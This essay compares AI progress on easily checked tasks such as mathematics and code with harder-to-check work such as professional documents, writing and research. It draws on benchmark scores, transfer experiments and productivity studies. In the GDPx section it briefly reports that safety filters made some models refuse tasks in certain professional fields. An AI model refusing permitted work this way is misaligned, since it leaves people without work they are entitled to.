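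On 26 October OpenAI announced a further result, saying that its model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true and false values that satisfy a list of short logical conditions. Checking a proposed answer is quick, but the hypothesis holds that the time needed to find one grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Researchers have used it in hundreds of papers to argue that other tasks can't be solved quickly, however easy they are to check. OpenAI says that its model found a faster algorithm on 16 October, and that Lean confirmed the proof the next day.

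Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, agreed to lead a review with Ryan Williams of MIT but stressed that their involvement didn't certify the result. If the proof holds up, at least one large family of easily checked problems is easier to solve than most computer scientists had assumed. The new algorithm still doesn't run in polynomial time, so whether P = NP remains open. OpenAI cautions that turning the theory into practical improvements will take significant further research, according to a statement quoted in The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics*.

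## Where the gains of reasoning models have landed

Mathematics meets most of Wei's criteria, so its rapid progress fits his law. Testing the other half of the prediction, that tasks without a good check lag behind, requires results from tasks that people have to judge.

### What people preferred in September 2024

When OpenAI announced o1, it reported how human trainers had compared o1-preview, an early version of the model, with GPT-4o. The trainers saw anonymous answers from both models to difficult open-ended prompts and said which they preferred. They favored o1-preview by a large margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not on some language tasks. One of these was personal writing, for which people preferred GPT-4o, according to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*.

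The Decoder reports that o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini also did especially well in mathematics, programming and complex prompts on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare different models' answers and vote on them. However, each model had just under 3,000 votes.

In OpenAI's comparison, people judged every category in the same way, so the weak result in writing can't be explained by having good tests for mathematics and none for prose. But the two models differed in more than their training. o1-preview wrote a long chain of reasoning before each answer, which helps with a calculation but may not help with a birthday message. The comparison is also old, and OpenAI has since withdrawn o1-preview.

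### Nine kinds of task

The table extends the comparison to late 2026. The middle columns show how well the usual way of scoring each kind of task meets the five properties in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. Many of these entries are judgements.

| Task | Objective truth | Fast | Scalable | Low noise | Graded | Measure of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest programming | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Codeforces rating: 808 for GPT-4o, 1,673 for o1 (September 2024) |
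| Mathematics with known answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | FrontierMath Tier 4: about 5% (July 2025), 39.6% (April 2026), 97.6% on a corrected set (September 2026) |
| Multiple-choice science | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | GPQA Diamond: 50.6% for GPT-4o, 77.3% for o1 (September 2024), 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro (April 2026) |
| Exploiting software flaws | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | CyberGym: 81.8% for GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
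| Software engineering | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Terminal-Bench 2.0: 82.7% for GPT-5.5 (April 2026); Terminal-Bench 4.0: 59.6% for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
| Operating a computer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | OSWorld 2.0: 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
| Forecasting | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Brier score of one model: 0.247 before training, 0.179 after (2026) |
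| Professional documents | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | GDPval: 12.4% for GPT-4o (tested September 2025), 84.9% for GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
| Personal writing | No | No | No | No | Partly | People preferred GPT-4o to o1-preview (September 2024) |

**Objective truth.** Answer keys and test suites can determine correctness in the first three rows, and an attack on a program either works or it doesn't. Software engineering is rated only "partly" because a program can pass every test and still be so badly organized that its owner rejects it. Professional documents are also mixed, since two accountants will agree that a total is wrong but may disagree about the tone of a letter.

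Whether a task meets a criterion can also depend on its definition. A letter asking for donations has no correct version, but a charity can count the money it brings in. Writing the letter fails Wei's first criterion if the goal is to write the best letter, but meets it if the goal is to raise the most money. Counting donations would also satisfy Karpathy's condition of an automated reward, but the task isn't fully resettable, because a charity can send a first letter to each donor only once.

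Running the tests for a large program can take minutes. The speed entry for forecasting is for events that haven't happened yet. It would be "yes" for past events.

The table's scale entries for professional documents and personal writing assume that a person reads each answer. If a developer uses a language model instead, grading becomes fast and scalable for both, but noisier. This is the most consequential judgement in the table because it determines whether professional work counts as hard to verify.

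**Noise.** Multiple-choice questions reward lucky guesses, and software engineering test suites have the faults already described. A single forecast's score depends partly on luck, so scores reflect forecasting quality only over many events. For personal writing, two readers may disagree about which answer is better.

**Grading.** Code can earn partial credit for each test it passes, but a multiple-choice answer can't. The last two rows are marked "partly" because people can rank several letters from best to worst, though this takes time.

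### Tasks that a program can score

In contest programming, a good check helps even after training has finished. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. The model had ten hours for six problems and could submit 50 programs for each. It wrote many more, and the submissions were selected using the contest's public tests, tests the model had written and a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points, in the 49th percentile, while choosing programs at random would have scored about 156. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem and used no selection, the score rose to 362, above the gold medal threshold, which shows that the model could already write programs good enough for gold but the selection method had failed to identify enough of them.

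The science questions are harder to reconcile with Wei's proposal. GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. OpenAI published separate results for each subject.

| Subject | GPT-4o | o1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 59.5% | 92.8% | 33.3 |
| Chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% | 24.5 |
| Biology | 61.6% | 69.2% | 7.6 |

In all three subjects, a program checks answers the same way, by comparing a letter with an answer key. If ease of checking determined the gain, the subjects should have improved by similar amounts. One plausible explanation is that physics questions more often require a long calculation, which o1 does well, while biology questions more often depend on whether the model has learned a particular fact. The biology figure is imprecise, however, because only 19 of the questions are about biology, so each is worth more than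 five percentage points.

By April 2026 the best models were close to the maximum score on GPQA Diamond. Mint's *ChatGPT GPT-5.5 vs Claude Opus 4.7 vs Gemini 3.1 Pro* lists scores of 93.6%, 94.2% and 94.3% for the three models in its title. It also reports a score of 39.6% for GPT-5.5 Pro on FrontierMath Tier 4. More than half of the rise on that benchmark therefore came in the following five months, though the exact amount is uncertain because the problem set was corrected.

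Software engineering has no equally clean series. Developers replace its benchmarks often, partly because of faulty tests and partly because models catch up with them. In April GPT-5.5 scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, and 58.6% on SWE-Bench Pro, which uses real programming problems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 69.4% and 64.3%. For September, Journal du Net's *Code, bureautique, recherche* lists newer tests:

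| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode (code ready to merge into a project) | 53.3% | 54.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| DeepSWE (complex code) | 74.1% | – |

These are high levels for difficult work, but they don't show how fast models got there.

Scores on cybersecurity benchmarks have also risen. GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on CyberGym in April, and OpenAI claimed 100% on another test, ExploitBench, in its September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

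The announcement also gives results for operating a computer by clicking and typing in ordinary programs. On OSWorld 2.0, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 81.8%, according to Anthropic. Tasks that look like ordinary office work can meet most of Wei's criteria because a developer can set up a virtual computer, let the model work and have a program check the result, although the program checks only what its author thought to inspect.

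### Professional work

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025 to compare models with experienced professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and mechanical engineers. Judges compare a model's work with a professional's work on the same task. The score is the share of tasks on which the model does well in this comparison, so 50% means that the model performs roughly as well as the professional, not that half of its answers were correct.

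| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GPT-4o | 12.4% |
| September 2025 | o3 | 34.1% |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 38.8% |
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 70.9% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

The first four scores come from TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*, the fifth from DevContentOps' *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.2* (2025), and the last two from Mint. TechRadar describes its numbers as wins, while DevContentOps counts wins and ties together. If the two counted differently, part of the jump between September and December comes from the counting. Small differences also mean little, since GPT-5.5 Pro, sold as the stronger version of GPT-5.5, scored 82.3%, below the standard version.

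Even so, a rise from 12.4% to 84.9% is too large for ties to explain. People preferred GPT-4o for personal writing in 2024, but on professional documents it lost to the human expert almost every time. Less than two years after o1, models won or tied most of these comparisons, even though a program can't score the work and a person needs far longer than a few seconds to judge it.

Some GDPval tasks are much easier to check than others, and the average may hide a difference in progress between them. TechRadar's examples include auditing purchase orders for inconsistent prices, which has right answers, and replying to a dissatisfied customer, which doesn't. If most of the progress came from tasks like the audit, GDPval would support Wei's claim after all. Testing this would require separate scores for the two kinds of task from the same graders.

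OpenAI has since built an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra.

Models do much less well on GDPx, an independent test that the research firm SemiAnalysis published on 2 November 2026. It covers eleven fields, including chip design, finance, law and biology. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports top scores of 12% for Claude Opus 5.5, 10.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 9.6% for GPT-6 Astra. A model has up to eight hours in a realistic working environment, whereas in GDPval it produces a document in one go. In the GDPx finance tasks, it also has to find what it needs among thousands of files.

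No model scored above zero in law, and only Gemini did in finance. The overall score is an equally weighted average of the eleven fields, according to Menow's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT*, so Opus 5.5's overall 12% means it averaged 14.7% (12 × 11 / 9) in the nine fields outside law and finance. Some of Opus's and Astra's failures were refusals. SemiAnalysis says safety filters held both models back in certain fields, and Astra comes first if cybersecurity, biology and alignment (tests of whether a model keeps to the rules of its task) are left out.

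The GDPx result fits Karpathy's prediction that models will lag at tasks combining knowledge of the world with context and common sense. But it's only one measurement at one date. If every model had scored zero on the same tasks a year earlier, 12% would be rapid progress. Task length is another complication, because a model has more chances to go wrong in a task with hundreds of steps, however easy the result is to check.

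### Writing, forecasting and research

Since the vote on o1-preview, the evidence on writing has been mostly impressions. Mint quotes a Reddit user who had considered writing a weakness of GPT-5.4 and found GPT-5.5 noticeably better. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra's prose as more direct, with less filler. A user's remark and a company's description of its own product can't establish how much models have improved at writing, or whether they have improved at it more slowly than at mathematics.

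Language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell, according to a study by Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) that *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) summarizes. The average can fall even as the best work improves, because when a book takes an afternoon to produce, people publish books that nobody would have bothered to write before. The drop in average quality therefore doesn't mean that the models got worse at writing.

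Subjective judgments can still produce a usable ranking if enough people vote. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) includes AA-3D, in which people rate interactive three-dimensional scenes built by models. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had a rating of 1,318 and Claude Fable 5.2 had 1,271. If the ratings follow the usual chess formula, Astra's 47-point lead means it would win about 57% of direct comparisons. Developers can use such a ranking to see which model people currently prefer, but not to measure how much either has improved since 2024, because each model's rating depends on which others are in the pool.

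Forecasting is the reverse case, because the outcome is undisputed but known only later. Experiments with past events, including the one by Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues that supplies the table's figures, show that training helps. But each measures only how much a training run improved one model, not how much the leading models have improved over two years. Because the experiments use different sets of questions, their results can't be combined into a series.

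Open-ended research may be the hardest work to score, since people often can't tell whether an idea was good until others have spent years building on it. Published scores mostly cover narrower work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific workflows on a computer, GPT-6 Astra scored 64.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.7% in September 2026, and by November GPT-6.2 Astra led. A model that can carry out an analysis someone else planned may still be poor at choosing what to investigate.

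Researchers who use the newest models complain that these models often produce poor work when asked for a complete new study. Judging only whether the result is usable can miss progress below that threshold. In the test where 12 models had to reproduce a 2018 experiment, later models met more and more of the requirements for years while nearly every attempt still failed.

Progress in physical work is even harder to judge. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 on the first version of Artificial Analysis's robotics test for language models, which covers understanding, planning and acting in the real world. That single score doesn't show how fast models are improving or whether one can run a laboratory.

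### More code, but little more software

Software engineering benchmarks measure whether a model completes a predefined task. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied how much finished software results from using AI tools. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, between 2022 and 2026. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier. Comparing them with developers from the same period who seemed not to use AI tools would have been risky, because many of those developers were probably using AI privately.

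The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests the next lines as a person types; agents that write code alongside the person; and agents that work alone until they finish. Together they raised commits, which are saved sets of changes, by about 180%. The number of projects a developer contributed to rose by about 50%, and releases, the packaged versions people can install, rose by about 30%.

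The contrast between the 180% rise in commits and the 30% rise in releases is slightly exaggerated. The three generations of tools contribute 36, 109 and 34 percentage points to the rise in commits, but only the first two contribute to the rise in releases, because agents working alone couldn't publish a release. Without the third generation, the gap is still large, with commits up 145% and releases up about 30%.

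Demirer and colleagues explain it by the human work that remains at each stage. Somebody has to combine the new code with the old, review it and decide when to publish. In their model, the output of a stage depends on what arrives from the stage before and on the human effort at that stage. If human effort stays constant and 1 stands for the level before a person adopted the tool, their best-fitting values give

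output = (0.75 × input^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete raised the number of lines of code by 228%, so the input to the next stage is 3.28. The formula gives 1.54, a 54% increase in the number of files changed. That 1.54 becomes the input for commits, and so on.

| Stage | Formula | Measured increase |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | starting point | 228% |
| Files changed | 54% | 51% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% |
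| Pull requests (changes sent for review) | 19% | 11% |
| Projects | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% |

According to the formula, releases would rise by at most 9.5% even if autocomplete produced unlimited code. The formula is deliberately simple, and the researchers chose its two parameters to fit these same five increases, so the close match isn't strong evidence that it is right. Agents working alongside a developer raised releases by 20%, and the researchers suggest that these agents also help with some of the later stages.

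People who choose to adopt a tool may be about to start a busy period anyway. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. Activity rose after people adopted either tool, but the burst soon faded. One tool had no lasting effect, and the other left commits about 23% higher, a far smaller effect than that of AI agents. The effect of the coding agent Claude Code also grew when its underlying model improved. Among people who adopted it within three weeks of its release in 2025, the effect on commits declined and then levelled off under Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, but rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5. This is some of the better evidence that progress in coding has reached actual work.

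It is less certain whether anyone benefited. The number of new apps rose from mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, less in Google's Play Store and hardly at all on SourceForge. But new apps as a group did not get more use in their first three months on any of the four platforms, as measured by ratings or downloads, and a larger share of them failed to find even a modest audience. Usage may be flat because the new apps are bad, because people haven't found them yet, or because people have only so much time for apps. The study leaves out software that companies write for themselves, where the benefits could be larger.

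Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026) summarizes Chen and Stratton's (2026) data on software development at more than 700 firms up to March 2026. After firms introduced agents that write code on their own, lines of code rose by 30% and commits by 20%, but the rate at which teams finished new features showed no statistically significant change. The average time between sending a change for review and accepting it rose by 49%, and the share of changes that reviewers sent back for correction nearly doubled. Four fifths of the firms had some form of AI review, but AI agents took part in only 10.8% of the reviews.

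These results seem to justify the "partly" entries for software engineering. A test suite can confirm within minutes that a change doesn't break anything it covers, and that may be enough to train a model. But the company still needs a person to decide whether the change is what it wanted, and that check has become the slow part. Both studies fit Keles's view that checking is the limit. They don't contradict Wei, whose law concerns how easily a model can learn a task, because a model can become excellent at writing code without the company finishing more features.

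### Why the percentages can't be compared

The table is not a valid basis for ranking the nine tasks by speed of progress. For example, GDPval rose by 72.5 points and GPQA Diamond by 43.7, but this doesn't mean that professional work improved faster than science questions.

The same improvement adds a different number of percentage points to a pass rate depending on where the model starts. Suppose training multiplies the odds of success (successes per failure) by four on every task. A pass rate of 10% then rises to 31%, a gain of 21 points, while 50% rises to 80%, a gain of 30, and 90% rises to 97%, a gain of 7.

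Even on a single benchmark, whether progress appears to slow can depend on how it is measured. On GPQA Diamond, scores rose 26.7 points from GPT-4o to o1 but only 17.0 points from o1 to Gemini 3.1 Pro, so progress slowed in points. However, the share of wrong answers fell by a factor of about two in the first step, from 49.4% to 22.7%, and by a factor of about four in the second, from 22.7% to 5.7%.

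Benchmarks also get harder. GPT-5.5 scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and five months later the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 59.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The score was lower because the tasks had changed, not because OpenAI's models had become worse at using a command line. Any comparison between GDPval and GDPx has the same problem, though it is less obvious.

Measured performance also depends on the scoring rule. IBTimes UK reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a test on spreadsheets and reports correctly in all five attempts. If every question were equally difficult, its success rate on a single attempt would be the fifth root of 0.625, or 91%. If it always solved some questions and never solved the others, the rate would be 62.5%. The actual rate is somewhere between these, so the same model's scores could differ by almost 30 points between leaderboards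 that use different rules. A legal benchmark in the same article gives otherwise good work a zero if it contains one invented citation.

When companies compare their models with competitors', the scores may not cover the same tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, but Fable's covers 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine that involved a substitute model.

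To compare rates of progress fairly, the same people would need to judge old and new models on every kind of task, answering the same question each time. OpenAI's 2024 vote came close to this but compared only two models. Repeating it with GPT-4o, o1 and the models of late 2026, with personal writing included, would test Karpathy's prediction far better than the percentages in the table.

### Which results fit the predictions

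Without comparable rates, the table can show only roughly whether tasks that meet most of the criteria improved a great deal and tasks that fail them improved little.

The criteria predict progress well in mathematics and contest programming, which each meet at least four of the five criteria and have improved greatly. They probably also predict progress in cybersecurity exercises and computer use, though the scores for those tasks start too late to show the full improvement. Personal writing was consistent with the criteria in September 2024, when it failed almost all of them and people voting on o1-preview's writing noticed no gain. No equally systematic evidence shows whether this is still true.

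Progress in forecasting is consistent with Wei's view of how much the speed of verification matters. Forecasting falls short of the criteria mainly because outcomes arrive late, and models improved once developers avoided the wait by using past events, whose outcomes were already known.

GDPval is the clearest exception. Its professional documents fail the criteria of speed and scale and only partly meet the other three, yet models went from losing almost every comparison to winning or drawing more than four in five. A language model with a rubric can score such documents in seconds, but it can also give a score to nearly anything else, including a poem. If that were enough to make a task verifiable, verifier's law would no longer predict which tasks will lag. A forecaster who had relied on the five criteria in 2024 would probably have expected much less progress on GDPval, whether that progress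 came from rubrics, skills carried over from mathematics and code, or imitation of expert work.

The uneven gains on GPQA Diamond are a smaller exception of another kind. Physics and biology answers are checked the same way, but o1 gained over four times as many points in physics as in biology. Wei's properties only describe how answers are checked, so they can't explain this difference.

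## Why some hard-to-check tasks improved too

Models now match or beat professionals in most of GDPval's comparisons of documents, though nobody can check such work in a few seconds. Skills learned from mathematics and code may have carried over to office work. Larger models, more pretraining and training on human preferences may also have helped, or developers may have worked hardest on the tasks their customers pay for. Models may also have improved more than anyone has measured at tasks that seem to lag, such as personal writing. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but each implies at least one prediction that the others don't.

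### Does mathematical training help elsewhere?

Transfer is improvement at tasks that a model didn't train on. If transfer explains the progress on hard-to-check work, a model trained only against automatic checks should get better at that work too, even if its size and pretraining stay the same.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, first tested more than 20 open reasoning models trained by other groups. Models trained with reinforcement learning usually carried some of their gains in mathematics over to other subjects, while models trained to imitate written solutions often got worse outside mathematics. Because these models differed in many other ways, the researchers also trained two copies of the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy using GRPO with an answer key, and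 the other to imitate correct solutions with long reasoning written by a larger model. Each score below is an average over four tests.

| Tests | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Science, code, planning and medicine | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Conversation, common sense, instructions and false claims | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

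(The study gives 60.0% as the last figure in the second row, but the four scores it lists average 51.0%.)

Imitation badly damaged the skills in the bottom row, while reinforcement learning slightly improved them. One reason may be that reinforcement learning changes a model less. When the two copies each wrote a resignation email, the original model would have ranked only 14 tokens differently in the reinforcement learning copy's email, compared with 158 in the imitation copy's.

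The improvement in the bottom row is less impressive than it looks. Huan and colleagues measure transfer with an index:

transferability index = average relative gain on other tests / average relative gain in mathematics × 100

The index after reinforcement learning is 29.3 in the bottom row. But on one of the four tests, which consists of questions about a conversation, the untrained model scored only 10.0%, so the rise to 28.2% counts as a relative gain of 182%. Without that test, the index drops to about 5. All four tests have answers that can be marked right or wrong, so the experiment shows that training on mathematics can help with other subjects, but not that it helps with work that is hard to check.

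Cheng, Hao and colleagues compared six fields in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025): mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and questions about tables. They trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 examples from one field at a time and tested them on all six. Scores in mathematics, code and science rose even when the training examples came from another field. Scores in the other three fields rose little unless the models had trained on examples from the same field.

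Every field had an automatic check that gave a 0 or a 1, so ease of checking can't explain this difference. Cheng and colleagues suspect that it comes from pretraining. The pretraining data probably contained far more mathematics, code and science than logic puzzles, so training in almost any field could bring out abilities the models already had. Cheng and colleagues didn't test this by changing the pretraining.

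Their results also suggest that training in some fields can transfer very little to others. Three 7-billion-parameter models that other groups had trained mainly on mathematics and science scored 1% or less on zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house. A model of the same size trained on all six fields, including zebra puzzles, scored 39.4%. Transfer can also be negative. Compared with training on an unfiltered set, training on harder mathematics problems raised a model's score on the 2024 AIME papers by 5.9 points but lowered its score on simple programming tasks by 9.2 points.

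*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports similarly uneven transfer between mathematics, code, general reasoning and database queries. It calculates a minimum accuracy that a trained model will almost certainly reach. Training in one field raised this minimum in another for nine of the twelve possible pairs. Training on mathematics helped the other fields most, while database queries gained little from training in any other field.

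### From mathematics to conversation

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested whether training against an automatic check also improves open-ended conversation. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, with the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts each, varying the source of the prompts and the source of the reward separately. A verifier compared the final answer with a reference answer, while a reward model scored the whole response without a reference. The conversation score is the share of comparisons in which another language model preferred the trained model's response to one from an early version of GPT-4.

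| Prompts | Reward | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8% | 82.9% | 64.2% |
| Many subjects | Verifier | 77.6% | 84.2% | 65.9% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 65.8% |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 73.7% |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 79.4% |

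Training on mathematics with a verifier more than doubled the conversation score. The gain was 37.7 points, about 71% of the 52.9 points the model gained from training on chat itself. On a second conversation test, AlpacaEval 2, the proportion was 45%. Cotra hoped for this kind of transfer in her reply to Narayanan, though a short conversation is much easier than planning a wedding.

More checkable data didn't close the remaining gap. General-Reasoner-4B, which another group had trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts, scored 65.0% on Arena-Hard. With chat prompts and a reward model, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.8% after training on 1,000 prompts to 61.2% after 5,000, although the 5,000-prompt run also had more training steps.

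Learning chatbot habits might explain part of the transfer, but probably not all of it. The untrained model had never learned to act as a chatbot, so any reinforcement learning might have taught it to give complete answers. But a copy trained to imitate 5,000 chat conversations, which should have taught it the same habits, scored only 12.6% on Arena-Hard.

The size of the gap depends on the judge. When Yin and colleagues replaced Qwen2-72B-Instruct with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, the chat-trained model's lead over the mathematics-trained one shrank from 15.2 points to 7.7. Both judges were language models, and human judges might find a smaller gap or none.

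Training on chat, which has no answer key, also transferred to mathematics, improving scores almost as much as training on mathematics did. This result counts against Wei's law, but the evidence may be weak because the model belongs to the Qwen family, whose mathematics scores can rise even with random rewards. A run with random rewards would show how much of the gain depended on the reward.

### One curve or two?

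Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, claims that every capability the company can measure, including code quality and success on open-ended tasks, "has so far followed the same curve". If so, hard-to-check tasks shouldn't be falling behind.

The company supports this with data from its own staff's sessions with its programming agent. Claude judged whether the sessions had succeeded without the user having to correct the agent. *RSI Is the New AGI* gives the following figures, read from the resulting chart. The last column compares the odds of success instead of percentage points.

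| Type of task | September 2025 | May 2026 | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Under 80% | About 90% | More than 2 |
| Routine | 65% | 90% | About 5 |
| Substantial | Under 40% | Over 80% | More than 6 |
| Open-ended | Under 20% | 76% | More than 12 |

Claude improved fastest on open-ended tasks, which is evidence against the idea that progress on them is slower. But Anthropic calls a task open-ended when the problem isn't clearly specified, and such a task can still be easy to check. In one example, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude had to find out why. The engineer didn't know what the answer would look like, but anyone could see whether the crashes had stopped. The measured improvement is also less certain because the mix of tasks changed over time and Claude was used to judge Claude's work.

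Anthropic also has evidence about work that is harder to check. Many employees thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all agreed. The company also picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A judge that knew how the session had ended preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026.

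This is progress in something like research judgement, but the 64% does little to show whether the model is better than the researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude remains far behind people at choosing goals, and that more computing and data may not produce good judgement.

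The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord is more doubtful. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80,000 Hours, 2026), an interview recorded in July, he attributes the recent leaps in mathematics and code to training against automatic checks. He says that almost everything else lacks such checks, and that there is little theory about how AI would become superhuman without them. If he is right, hard-to-check skills may improve on a different trajectory and level off at a lower level.

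The interview's summary supports this with an argument about how training works, not with measurements of two curves. Ord's example is an AI that would have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés before learning to run a profitable one. A café's profit is easy to check from its accounts, but each attempt is slow and expensive and can't start again from the same position. The example therefore supports Wei's emphasis on speed and Karpathy's on resetting more than it supports a general division between checkable and uncheckable work.

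Ord and Anthropic could both be right, because Anthropic's claim covers only capabilities it can measure, which don't include running a café. Yin and colleagues' results also support part of each view. Training with a verifier improved conversation, as one would expect from a shared curve, but the improvement levelled off below the level reached with a reward model. However, this lower plateau was found for only one training method, and developers can use others.

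### Larger models and direct training

Pretraining data includes letters, arguments and reports as well as equations. A larger model, or one trained on more text, may therefore write better without any reinforcement learning. If this explanation is right, hard-to-check skills should improve from one base model to the next, even if mathematics scores don't.

Yin and colleagues' data can serve as a small test, although they didn't collect them for this purpose. Before any reinforcement learning, their 8-billion-parameter model scored 45.6% on Arena-Hard, compared with 26.5% for the 4-billion-parameter one. But the larger model did slightly worse on MATH-500 (68.4% against 71.6%) and much worse on HumanEval (32.9% against 58.5%). Two models are too few to establish a trend, and scores before reinforcement learning depend heavily on whether a model happens to use the expected format.

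An older example is explaining why a joke is funny, which Anthropic lists among the qualitative skills that AI lacked at first and later acquired. Google's PaLM could explain jokes in 2022, two years before o1, so the skill can't have come from RLVR.

Developers can also train hard-to-check skills directly, with preferences or rubrics. If this training caused the improvement, scores should rise most on the kinds of request that the reward covers and change little in mathematics. Yin and colleagues found this pattern when they kept the questions from many subjects and replaced the verifier with a reward model. The conversation score rose by 7.8 points, while no mathematics score changed by more than 1.5.

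Researchers are looking for better rewards for writing. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a reward learned from expert writing, because no program can verify open-ended prose. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) turns writing into a game in which players vote on who is the spy, so a program can check their votes. It reports gains in summarization, creative writing and mathematics.

Nobody outside the companies can tell how much each kind of training contributed to the improvement on GDPval. The companies could find out by testing each base model on the same professional tasks before reinforcement learning, after training on mathematics and code, and after training on preferences or rubrics.

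### Where developers put their effort

Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), gave two reasons for the dramatic progress of coding agents. The first was that code has verifiable rewards, such as whether a program passes its tests. The second was that coding tasks are worth much more to business customers, so the largest part of the team works on improving performance on them.

The second reason, commercial demand, would give code a lead even if code were no easier to train on than other tasks. Of two equally checkable tasks, the one with paying customers should improve faster. Lucrative tasks that are hard to check should also improve, which fits the GDPval results. Personal writing, such as birthday messages, would lag because few companies pay for it.

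Karpathy contrasted OpenAI's best coding agent with its voice mode, which gets simple questions wrong. Willison points out that the voice mode runs on a much older and weaker model, whose knowledge ends in April 2024. At least part of the contrast therefore comes from OpenAI's choice of model rather than from how easy it is to check spoken answers.

The business explanation doesn't fit research mathematics well, because progress there has been among the fastest even though few customers pay for proofs. Developers may value the prestige, but an explanation that counts prestige as well as revenue can fit almost any result.

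Testing the explanation properly would require knowing how much each company spends on each type of task. The companies don't publish those figures, so the only evidence is indirect. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build environments to teach models how to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel.

Such spending also makes the tasks easier to check, because every environment needs a way to score attempts. Building a financial model in Excel may meet more of Wei's criteria in 2026 than it did in 2024 because someone paid for the tests. If so, investment and verifiability are not competing causes. The criteria would still describe what training needs, but demand for the work would determine which tasks come to meet them.

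### Progress that is hard to see

Some of the lag in writing may come from the measurements. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) describes human evaluation of creative writing as slow and expensive, with low agreement between raters. It also describes general-purpose language models as unreliable and biased judges.

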